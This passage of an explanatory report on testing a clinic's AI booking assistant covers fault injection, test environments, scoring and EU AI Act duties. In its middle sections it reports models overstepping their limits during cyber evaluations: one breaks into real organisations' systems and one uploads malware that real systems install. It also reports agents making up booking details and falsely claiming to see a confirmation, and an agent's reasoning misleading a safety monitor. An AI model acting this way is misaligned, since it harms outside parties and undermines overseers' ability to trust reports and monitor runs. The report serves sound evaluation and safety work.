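|---|---|---|
| Four polyps, largest 12 mm | Return early | The recommendation is right, but the model misread the report |
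| Six polyps, largest 12 mm | Normal interval | The model read the report correctly but misapplied the guideline |
| Four polyps, largest 8 mm | Normal interval | The model applied the guideline correctly to facts it had misread |

An output test would pass the first row, but the same misreading would be dangerous for a patient with six small polyps. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) reports that SoftServe sometimes found recommendations that matched the experts' even though the fact check had failed, possibly because several criteria can lead to the same advice. The report omits how often this happened because the results are confidential.

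The tests used about 100 old reports and took the two teams around 30 hours. The code left out a few unusual cases, so a disagreement could come from an error in the code. The hospital also had to change its prompt so that the model would list the facts in a form that code could read, which meant SoftServe tested a slightly different system from the one the hospital had been using.

### What the published schemes leave out

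The Starter Kit covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. It describes the model, the system prompt, the filters on inputs and outputs, and the store of documents that retrieval searches. It has no tests for a database that saves bookings or a workflow that sends texts. The kit is meant to complement ordinary software testing, which presumably covers those parts. But an ordinary test of the database might send it only sensible bookings, and a test of the assistant might end once the assistant makes its request. Neither test would show what the database does with a plausible request for the wrong day.

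The *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, is broader. It has 32 tests in four layers.

| Layer | Number of tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Indirect prompt injection, limits on agents' behaviour, over-reliance on AI |
| Model | 7 | Poisoned training data, robustness to new data |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Tampering in the supply chain, plugins that exceed their bounds |
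| Data | 5 | Exposure of training data, diversity of datasets, consent |

These layers extend further upstream than the kit's components, to the training data. But the titles in the data layer concern leaks, harmful content, diversity and consent, and none mentions outdated or missing records. Downstream, the closest titles are on agents' limits, plugins and over-reliance. No title mentions an appointment that the database saves twice or a text that never arrives. Many of the tests check what an attacker could do or what a model could reveal, but the clinic's most frequent faults happen without an attacker.

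STPA fills the downstream gap because it includes a search for reasons why a good command might not take effect. However, it has no ready-made test cases and no guidance on how many to run. The clinic can use STPA to make its list and then take tests from the other two schemes where they fit, such as OWASP's test of indirect prompt injection for the scanned letters.

### How many cases a rare failure needs

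Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of cases, and testers run *n* cases that they have drawn at random. The chance that one case passes is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a failure rate of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, testers would expect one failure on average in 10,000 cases. But the chance of seeing any is only

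1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To find the number of cases for a chosen level of confidence *C*, set the formula equal to *C* and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

This gives about 30,000 cases for 95% confidence and about 92,100 for 99.99%.

Both Singapore documents give a much lower number. A guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI, in the AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot, puts the requirement for 99.99% confidence at approximately 10,000 prompts, and a footnote in the Starter Kit repeats it. The correct number is about nine times higher. A team that ran only 10,000 cases would have a 37% chance of missing a problem of this size. Both documents use the number to argue that brute-force testing is impractical, and the correction strengthens that argument.

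Small tests can miss much higher failure rates. The kit suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic, and more where the risk is higher. If the clinic tested the assistant on 50 dangerous results and it handled all of them correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence, or about 106 patients a year. The kit also recommends a threshold of zero failures for the most serious outputs, but "zero failures" means little unless the number of cases is reported with it.

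The formula assumes that testers recognise every failure. If their scoring catches only half of the failures, they observe half the true rate and need about twice as many cases. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but repeated runs of the same few patients are not.

### Why the clinic does not need full coverage

One could object that testing the whole system would take too much work. If testing for a single rare failure takes 30,000 cases, doing so in each of 78,125 states is not feasible. Even one set of 30,000 cases would take 1,000 hours of a nurse's time, at two minutes per case to establish the right action.

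The objection is right about random testing, but most of those cases would not contain the fault. At the clinic's rates, only about 1 result in 20,000 is both outdated and dangerous. If the assistant misses 70% of these, testers must replay about 85,600 ordinary results for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. If they instead plant an outdated value in the record of a patient whose potassium is 6.3, every case contains the fault, and three cases give a 97% chance. Because they planted the fault, they also know what the right action is.

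Planted faults also help confirm a repair. Suppose the clinic gives the assistant access to the laboratory's log of sample times, then plants 59 outdated values in varied cases, and the assistant catches them all. The clinic can then be 95% confident that the assistant misses fewer than 5% of such cases. With about 18 hidden dangerous results a year, that means fewer than one missed patient a year on average. Random testing would need about 1.2 million results to support the same conclusion.

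This saving depends on the planted cases resembling real ones and on the clinic knowing how often the fault occurs, which it can learn only from live data. Testers can also plant only faults that somebody has thought of, so the clinic should keep comparing a random sample of live results with the laboratory's log, which can expose faults missing from its list.

Seven stages with four kinds of fault each give 28 single faults. Testing each fault with 59 cases would take 1,652 runs, which is fewer than the clinic's results for two days. Testing all 336 pairs of faults at different stages the same way would take almost 20,000 runs. The clinic can test only the pairs with a shared cause, such as an outdated feed and a later check that reads the same record.

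The table records the clinic's choices for single faults. Each row covers what a stage passes on, so it includes the interface after that stage. "Whole chain" means testers plant the fault at that stage and check what reaches the database, the patient and the nurse. "Alone" means they test the stage by itself. The clinic has left four cells untested. Three are for a repeated result, record or block of retrieved text, which would at worst waste an appointment, the least serious of the three harms. The fourth is for an outdated appointments database, which is likely only after staff restore a backup, when they can check the day's bookings by hand.

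| Stage | Wrong | Outdated | Missing or late | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory feed | Whole chain | Whole chain | Whole chain | **Untested** |
| Patient record | Whole chain | Whole chain | Alone | **Untested** |
| Retrieval | Whole chain | Alone | Whole chain | **Untested** |
| Model core | Alone | With and without memory | Alone | Whole chain |
| Booking tool | Alone | Whole chain | Whole chain | Whole chain |
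| Appointments database | Alone | **Untested** | Alone | Alone |
| Notification workflow | Whole chain | Whole chain | Whole chain | Alone |

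## Test environments, injected faults and scoring

The clinic has a list of faults to plant, but it cannot plant most of them in the system that serves its patients. A false potassium value in the live feed could lead the clinic to call in a healthy person or leave an ill one at home. Testing in a sealed copy of the system protects patients, but it does not test any part that the clinic has replaced with an imitation. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises the imitation.

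Singapore AISI asks testers to reach the system in the same way as its users and to reproduce its tools, filters and memory, without affecting live services. These aims conflict whenever the most realistic version of a component is the live one.

### Four kinds of test environment

| Environment | What it can reveal | What it can miss | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | How the assistant responds to rare faults | Anything the real tool does differently | Nothing, if it is sealed |
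| Recorded responses | How one changed response alters a run | Calls that are not in the recording | Nothing, unless new calls go to live tools |
| Staging copy | Double bookings, lost rows, stopped workflows | How patients and nurses respond | Live data, if the copy holds live passwords |
| Limited live trial | Real data and real people's responses | Rare faults | Patients |

A simulated booking tool returns whatever the testers choose, so they can produce a rare fault a hundred times in an afternoon. Responses recorded from the real tool are more realistic, but they cover only the calls the agent made during the recording. If the agent makes a different call during a test, the test software has to stop the run, make up a response or contact the real tool.

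A staging copy runs the real software on separate machines. It can show whether the database saves a booking twice, which a simulated tool cannot. To make the copy safe, the clinic has to remove every live password, replace patients' phone numbers with testers' numbers and block outgoing connections. The agent at PocketOS was working in staging when it found a token that let it delete the live database.

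In a limited live trial, the assistant could propose bookings for two weeks while a nurse decided which ones to make. But at five dangerous results a day, the trial would cover only about 70 of them, too few to rule out a rare failure.

### What agents do when a test looks like a test

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents would leak sensitive data with no attacker involved. Each institute gave three models 12 routine tasks, such as handling a refund or welcoming a new employee, and ran each task ten times per model.

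Most of the tools were local copies with invented data. Slack, a workplace messaging service, was too difficult to imitate, so the Korean institute connected agents to a real workspace where people could see their messages. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which the test data included addresses such as bob@example.com, and agents tended to assume that the scenarios were artificial. The institutes therefore worked hard to make the later tests realistic.

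In the new exercise, agents still sometimes concluded that they were being tested. In a flight-booking task, one agent decided that the website was a demonstration after its card details were rejected, and looked for a test payment button. Another could not open the booking site and, reasoning that this was a test, made up reservation details to put in the user's calendar. Agents rarely mentioned being tested, and did so in only one of the 12 tasks, but an agent can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

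The test software affected the scores too. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best model was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of runs with Singapore's software and 35.0% with Korea's, even though the scoring criteria and the model that judged the runs were the same. This is another reason for the clinic to use the same environment when it compares two versions of its assistant.

### When a sealed environment was open

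An unrealistic test environment gives a misleading score, but a poorly isolated one can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

The tests measured hacking ability by having each model look for a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's machines. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet without either company knowing. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search.

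The models handled the situation differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. The company had the same name as the fictional one, so the model assumed it was part of the exercise and continued.
- An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but when Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it usually continued.
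- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were not.

Anthropic has studied the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in less depth.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It revised this view in September after rerunning Mythos 5 with altered evidence. When the evidence that the environment was real was clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted in much the same way, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also regretted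 making strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, is conducting its own investigation.

Anthropic thinks none of this would have happened if the environments had been sealed, but sealing them would also have hidden how badly the models behave when isolation fails. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the simulation can't show what they would do on the real internet.

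### Lessons for isolation

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that the task has a solution, because agents that face an impossible task often look for other routes. It also asks them to have a monitor follow each run and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

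Testers should also phrase limits as instructions rather than statements of fact. If someone has left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches is fake.

Testers sometimes give a model internet access on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute did this with Mythos 5 in a similar exercise, to measure its full abilities. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Anthropic later replayed one of these runs with changes. A warning about real harm, inserted before the attack began, cut the share of reruns in which the model attacked from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in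 only 2% of reruns, or 5% when given explicit evidence that it was dealing with real people. Testers therefore need a way to stop a run without relying on the model's judgement.

A test of the clinic's assistant could accidentally text a real patient. Before each round of tests, someone should try to text an outside phone and open the live database from the staging copy, and confirm that both attempts fail.

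### What a valid fault test needs

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a known fault to see how the system responds. A wrong result after a planted fault does not prove that the fault caused it, or that the agent should have noticed. A valid test needs:

1. A clean run of the same case for comparison, as in Kraishan's and Gurram's experiments.
2. Proof that the fault took effect. In Kaynar and colleagues' study, more than a quarter of the "partial data" faults left the tool's result unchanged.
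3. Repeated runs with and without the fault.
4. A record of whether the agent could have discovered the fault, and whether it did so in time.

Recording and replaying tool responses makes a faulty run much easier to compare with a clean one. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) first runs an agent with working tools and saves every response. It then runs the agent again with the saved responses but changes one of them, for example to a timeout. A developer can add a remedy and run the agent a third time with the same fault. Calls missing from the recording go to the live tools, so a replay still needs isolation if any tool has side effects.

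Five agents were tested on 120 cases, ten for each of 12 kinds of fault. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77, and all five did worst on outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. In one case, the user asked for India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion instead of a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. The tool's response included the year, but three agents presented the old figure as current.

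Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success rate on timeouts from 30% to 100%. With outdated data, the agent passed only three or four cases in ten, whichever remedy Mazumder and Lia applied. This is to be expected, because an outdated value is a silent fault and triggers no retry. The percentages are rough because there were only ten cases of each kind. If the clinic tested its retries only with timeouts, it could wrongly conclude that its assistant can cope with faulty tools.

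### Could the agent have known?

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the fourth requirement. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to change a flight. The tool reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged. The agent could discover this by looking up the reservation.

Suppose two agents wrongly tell a user that the flight has changed. One looks up the reservation only after making the claim. The other looks it up first, sees the old flight and makes the claim anyway. Their final answers are the same, but the first agent failed to check before answering and the second ignored what it found.

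To separate such cases, the researchers record two steps in each run: *E*, when the agent has received enough evidence to contradict the false information, and *U*, when it first uses the affected fact. The agent had the evidence in time only if *E* comes before *U*. The evidence must concern the same reservation and come from a source that the planted fault did not alter. The test includes a fault only if some permitted series of actions would have revealed it before the agent needed the fact.

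The researchers ran 1,191 tests with planted faults on five agents in τ-bench's simulated shop and airline. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs and afterwards in the other 27. Counting all 44 as cases of ignoring the evidence would overstate that failure by a factor of more than two.

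What the clinic should repair depends on why the assistant relied on an outdated result of 4.4 and booked nothing. If no tool would have shown the assistant when the nurse took the sample, the clinic has to provide access to the laboratory's log. If the assistant had access but did not look, ordinary software can fetch the sample time on every run. If it saw that the sample was a month old and still booked nothing, the clinic needs a different prompt or model, or a separate check that blocks the decision.

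### Three ways to score a run

Testers can score a run by its end state, by its trace, or by asking a language model to judge it. Suppose a patient's potassium is 6.3, and the assistant reports that it has booked a repeat test at 15:40. Each of these faults would escape two of the three checks:

| What happened | Check of the database | Rules applied to the trace | Model judging the text message |
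|---|---|---|---|
| The booking tool reported success but saved nothing | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The assistant opened another patient's record before making the right booking | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The text gave the right time but added that there was no hurry | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The scoring rules for a trace depend on the task. Singapore AISI recommends checking the exact sequence of calls when an agent has a fixed workflow. An agent with more freedom may reach the right result through a different sequence, so testers should check milestones instead, such as whether it updated the correct file.

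Testers can also use traces to find false claims. In the joint exercise, an agent clicked a payment button and said it could see a confirmation, although it had never looked at the next page. It then added two flights to a real calendar and told the user that the booking was complete. A tester who checked only the calendar would have found both flights, but not that the agent had never checked for a confirmation.

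Traces can also reveal masking, where a correct answer comes from a faulty calculation. For example, an agent might add up revenue when the question asks for an average and still name the right region. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write database queries for 100 questions under each of three prompts. It answered 20, 22 and 24 questions correctly, but 11, 13 and 11 of those answers came from queries that failed a check of the calculation. The check compared each query with a reference query, so it may have rejected some valid alternatives. A stronger model would probably get fewer answers right by luck.

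### How far to trust a model as judge

A judging model can read thousands of traces and assess things that fixed rules cannot, such as tone. But its verdicts may vary from run to run, and it may have the same biases as the system it judges.

Precise questions help the judge reach the same answers as people. For example, the institutes asked their judge whether an email contained an access key, instead of whether it contained anything sensitive. When people checked a tenth of the runs, they agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the individual criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. In the earlier round, with other models, people and the judge had disagreed on 18% of the safety scores at both institutes.

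Some of the remaining disagreements were about what counts as safe. One agent had to summarise a list of software problems and remove any secrets, but it read only the titles, so it never saw the secrets. The judge passed it, while the human reviewer thought the test did not apply. Baek and colleagues report such cases separately, because an agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything by email. Similarly, the clinic's assistant would score perfectly on avoiding double bookings if it never booked anyone.

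An agent's explanations can also mislead a judge. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a model that reviews runs afterwards, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Testers can score a sample of runs both with and without the agent's reasoning and read the ones where the verdicts differ.

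### Programs that are right only once

Even an accurate check of the end state can be run too early. *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) tested 11 models on 40 tasks, each of which required a program that keeps a table up to date as new data arrives. In the usual test, which runs the program once on a fixed set of data, between 86% and 100% of each model's programs passed.

Kothari then delivered the same records late, twice or out of order, or interrupted the program and restarted it. The order of delivery should not matter, so a program passed only if

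final table = table calculated from the complete set of records

for every delivery schedule. Of the programs that had passed the first test, between 7.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 79.2% (Codestral) now produced a wrong table without any error.

The models had received no warning about irregular deliveries. Adding one cut one model's silent failures from 48.2% to 10.5% but raised its crashes from 9.0% to 37.0%, so the total fell only from 57.2% to 47.5%. Kothari describes this as moving the failure instead of removing it. The warning could still be worthwhile for the clinic, because a crash is easier to notice than a wrong table.

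The experiment also reveals a gap in the clinic's test plan, which left out repeated laboratory results because they seemed likely at worst to waste an appointment. If the laboratory resends Monday's 4.4 after Tuesday's 6.3, and the record treats the last message to arrive as the newest result, it will show 4.4 as the current value instead of 6.3. Testers should replay a week of messages in several orders, with some repeated, and check that each patient's record ends up the same every time.

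### When to test again

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. Five kinds of change should trigger new tests:

| Change | Example | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces or updates it, even under the same name | All stored cases and planted faults |
| Prompt | Someone edits the system prompt or the code that assembles the input | Stored cases with the old and new input |
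| Data format | The laboratory renames a field or changes a unit | Feed, record and retrieval, then a 6.3 through the whole chain |
| Tool | The booking tool gains the power to cancel appointments | Permissions, retries and injected instructions |
| Recipient | Alerts go to a new team | Delivery, response time and what each message reveals |

Running every test after every small change would be slow and expensive. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper first step that engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services developed. They replace the model with prewritten responses, so the software around it receives the same input every time. Automatic checks compare the trace with the expected one, and a failed check stops the release. At the clinic, a prewritten request for 15:40 should always produce one database row and one text. These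 tests don't show what the real model would request, so changes to the model or prompt still need tests with the real model.

Live monitoring measures how often faults occur in practice and can detect unannounced changes, such as a new field name at the laboratory. Singapore AISI suggests that testers decide before release how often to reassess the system and which findings should trigger escalation.

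The clinic could send an invented patient with a potassium of 6.3 through the live system every morning, using a tester's phone number and a reserved appointment. If a stage stopped working completely, staff would know within a day, though about five real patients with dangerous results might be affected in that time. But if 2% of texts failed at random, the invented patient's text would fail only about once in 50 days. To find such partial faults, the clinic also has to count failures among real patients' texts.

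## Who has to test which part

Someone will retest the system after a change only if they know about the change and see the test as their job. In the clinic's chain, that person could work for any of five organisations. The laboratory runs the feed. One company supplies the patient record and the appointments database, and another trains the model. The application builder, a third company, supplies retrieval, the system prompt, the booking tool and the notification workflow. The clinic uses the finished assistant.

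### Five parties and one untested interface

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Samples, sample times and the messages it sends | The feed's fields and units | Whether each message matches the instrument's reading |
| Record supplier | Its own software, and patients' records if the clinic allows it | How the software files results and stores bookings | Filing and booking, with messages it writes itself |
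| Model developer | The model and its general test results | The model and its filters | How the model behaves in general cases |
| Application builder | Prompts, tool calls and traces | Retrieval, the system prompt and the tools | The steps from a filed result to a sent text |
| Clinic | Patients, staff and texts that fail | The 6.0 rule, staffing and the choice of suppliers | The whole chain, but mostly from outside |

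As Neumann and Singh observe, typically no party sees everything. Parties can also test everything they see and still leave a gap between them.

Suppose the laboratory resends Monday's potassium result of 4.4 to correct a doctor's name, and it arrives after Tuesday's 6.3. The laboratory's test confirms that the message carries Monday's sample time. The record supplier's software sorts results by arrival, as its manual explains, and the supplier's test messages always arrive in order. The builder starts its tests with results already in the record. The model developer tests the model without any of this software. All four parties' tests pass, but the record now shows 4.4 as the patient's latest potassium.

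The clinic could have found the fault in a few minutes by sending two results in the wrong order. It assumed that its suppliers had run this test, but each supplier had tested only its own side of the interface.

### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and AI systems. Recital 97, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, states that models are components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". The model developer is therefore the provider of the model, the builder is the provider of the system, and the clinic is a deployer because it uses the system.

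Most of the testing duties concern high-risk systems. The clinic's assistant would probably be one if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. The provider's description matters a great deal for an AI component inside a larger product. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the definition of a safety component. Its recitals exclude AI intended only for purposes such as automation, convenience or efficient service. A builder could try to describe a booking component that way, although a missed booking would be just as dangerous whatever the description.

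Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, the provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life. Before sale, the provider must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds that the provider has set in advance. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Outdated results are covered, because the provider could make the assistant reject any value without a recent sample time. A shortage of nurses on Saturdays is mostly not, though the provider could warn the clinic that someone has to read the alerts.

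The rules on data have a gap at the start of the clinic's chain. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's text, sets quality standards for training, validation and testing data, but does not mention the live data that a finished system reads. The European Commission's *Article 26*, as worded in May 2026, requires a deployer to ensure that this input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that the deployer controls it. It does not require the data to be correct or current. A result of 4.4 from last month that appears under today's date is a relevant kind of data, and the laboratory controls it, so neither article clearly requires anyone to check it.

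The duty of robustness covers part of this gap. In its April 2026 wording, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors in the system or its environment, including errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. A faulty laboratory feed fits that description well, but "as resilient as possible" sets no pass mark for testers. The article also requires providers to deal with feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale. It is unclear whether an assistant that saves notes while its model core stays the same "learns" in this sense.

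The Act also regulates what suppliers tell the builder. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The list has included AI models since July 2026, but it does not include data. Because of this, and because the laboratory's contract is with the clinic, the duty may not cover the interface where the fault occurred.

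The clinic could also become a provider by accident. If it bought a general office assistant and used it to decide which patients need urgent blood tests, this change to the assistant's intended purpose might make the system high-risk. The clinic would then take over the provider's duties under Article 25. The original provider would have to tell the clinic about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

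### Which duties apply in December 2026

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that medical devices are in the later group. According to the amending regulation, the high-risk rules were delayed because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

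The Act therefore already requires the model developer to document its model, but if the assistant is a medical device, the builder won't have to test the whole system under the Act for another 20 months. EU medical device law applies in the meantime. An assistant already in use by August 2028 could remain outside the high-risk rules for longer. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act will cover existing high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, and that a separate rule applies to systems that public authorities use.

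For now, the builder can rely on the model developer's duty to share information. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer to give system providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and to keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, input and output formats, release date and the origin of its training data. The list doesn't include test results, which the developer must document for the authorities, or advance notice of changes to the model.

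A builder that doesn't receive the required information can complain to the Commission, which opened a *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2026) in July. The channel is for firms that build systems on a model, so a clinic that only uses such a system would have to ask the system's builder to complain.

### An update that affects someone else's system

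Schnurr (2026) wrote *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* for CERRE, a research centre on regulation whose members include Apple and Microsoft. The paper describes a hypothetical hospital that uses four AI systems in sequence. They come from different suppliers, and each has passed its own assessment. System A estimates how risky an operation is for a patient. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to set the alarm limits on the ward. System D uses System C's output to help allocate beds.

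The supplier of System A then releases a routine update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose System C sets tighter alarm limits only for patients with an estimated risk of 10% or more, and the update lowers one patient's estimate from 11% to 9%. She now gets looser limits, although neither her condition nor System C has changed. System C's supplier had tested the limits with the old estimates, so making System A more accurate can make System C less safe.

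The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This update would probably not count as one, because System A's supplier had announced such changes in its original assessment. Schnurr finds that the Act largely lacks rules on how firms should tell one another about changes. He wrote before the July amendment became law, but the amended Article 25 still contains no general duty to give notice of changes. He also suggests periodically checking whether many small updates add up to a substantial one. Such checks would help with gradual change in one system, but in the hospital a single update is enough to cause the problem.

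### Three industries with older rules

Medical devices, cars and banking all had rules about testing before language models arrived. Their main documents treat the boundary of the evidence differently.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled software in medical devices. It recommends that manufacturers describe a device's inputs and its place in the clinical workflow, test it on data that represents the intended patients, and show that users can understand its output. Separate FDA guidance from 2017 covers devices that exchange data with other products. FDA guidance is not binding, and the 2025 draft may be revised.

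The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera that cannot detect a pedestrian against low sun. It also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI components and connects their errors to the safety of the whole vehicle. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

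The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to UK banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The regulator expects these banks to check a model's input data and the systems that run it. A bank that buys a model still has to validate its own use of it.

| Sector | Inputs | Connected systems | Human users | Who answers for the whole |
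|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (US) | Included | Included at the device's interfaces | Included | The manufacturer |
| Road vehicles | Included, with driving conditions | Included within the vehicle | Included, with foreseeable misuse | The vehicle maker |
| Banking (UK) | Included | Partly, through the systems that run the model | Partly, through limits on use and manual adjustments | The bank |

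All three include inputs, so the omission of live data from the AI Act's data article looks more like an oversight than a principle. In banking, the organisation that uses the model is responsible for the whole system, while in the other two, the firm that assembles the product is responsible.

Carmakers also have long experience of testing a part before anyone knows where it will go. An older standard, ISO 26262, lets a supplier analyse such a part based on written assumptions about its use. McDermid and colleagues find this difficult in practice, and give the example of a flat electric motor. A car might have one at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors only at the back. The supplier has to analyse every arrangement, which is more work than analysing only the one a carmaker has chosen.

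### Should the deployer or the suppliers answer for the whole?

One position is that the clinic should be responsible for the whole chain because only the clinic knows how it uses the assistant. It chose the 6.0 rule, knows that it keeps 15 same-day appointments free, and can find out whether anyone reads alerts on a Saturday. The clinic also has only one combination to test. If the record supplier's software works with 30 laboratories, four application builders and three models, the supplier would have to test 360 combinations to cover every customer.

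The opposing position is that suppliers should be responsible for testing their parts because only they can inspect them. The clinic can find out that its assistant sometimes books the wrong day, but it can't look inside the model or read the record supplier's code. Suppliers can also spread the cost of testing. If 200 clinics use the same record software, one test of how it sorts late results protects all of them. If each clinic had to run that test itself, most of the work would be duplicated, and the smallest clinics would probably skip it.

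Each argument is right about one kind of test. Suppliers are better placed to test behaviour that is the same for every customer, and the clinic is better placed to test anything that depends on its own patients, rules and staff. Neither argument settles who should test the interface between the laboratory and the record.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a legal article on dividing duties between model developers, builders and deployers, draws on the principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. These lead to different answers for the resent potassium result. The laboratory controls the message. The record supplier could most easily foresee the problem, because it has many laboratories as customers. The clinic and the builder both benefit from the assistant. The clinic is most capable of running the test, because it has access to both sides. The principles help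 to list candidates to run the test, but someone still has to choose one.

The most workable arrangement is to make whoever selected and connected two parts responsible for the connection. The builder would then be responsible for everything between retrieval and the text message. The clinic would be responsible for the connection between the laboratory and the record, because it chose both. Each supplier would still be responsible for what it has said about its own part. This is fair to the clinic only if it can get what it needs from its suppliers to find faults, including sample times, test access and warnings of changes.

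### What contracts, traces, notices and outside testers can do

A contract can give the clinic that access. It can require the laboratory to include the sample time in every message, accept test messages and give 30 days' notice before renaming a field. It can also name one owner for each interface, which costs nothing and would have exposed the gap between the laboratory and the record. But a contract binds only the parties to it, and the clinic has none with the model developer. A small clinic may also have to accept a large supplier's standard terms. The amended Article 25 allows the EU's AI Office to publish model contract terms, which could help small buyers ask for more, though suppliers could refuse them.

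Shared traces help after something goes wrong. If every stage logs the laboratory's sample number, the clinic can follow one result from the feed to the text message and find the point where 6.3 became 4.4. Each firm can keep its own log and hand over only the entries for that sample, so the model developer doesn't need to receive a patient's whole history. Firms have to keep the logs long enough for an investigation. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but only those under their control. A shared trace also can't reveal an error made before the first entry, such as a swapped label on a blood tube.

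The clinic relies on change notices to know when to repeat its tests, but a supplier can warn only about changes it considers important. In Schnurr's hospital, the supplier of System A might not know that System C uses System A's estimate. If suppliers sent a notice about every change, however, the clinic could have too much to test. Four suppliers each releasing two updates a month would send 96 notices a year, and at five hours of testing per notice, the clinic would need 480 hours. Notices are more useful if suppliers specify whether a format, a unit, the meaning of a score or the model version has changed, because the clinic can then rerun only the tests that depend on it. Suppliers should also keep the old version available for a few weeks so that the clinic can compare the two.

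Users also have to report problems back to developers. Schnurr points out that a company selling access to a general model through an API may be unable to monitor how all its customers use it. If an update makes the clinic's assistant worse, the developer will find out only if the clinic tells the builder and the builder tells the developer.

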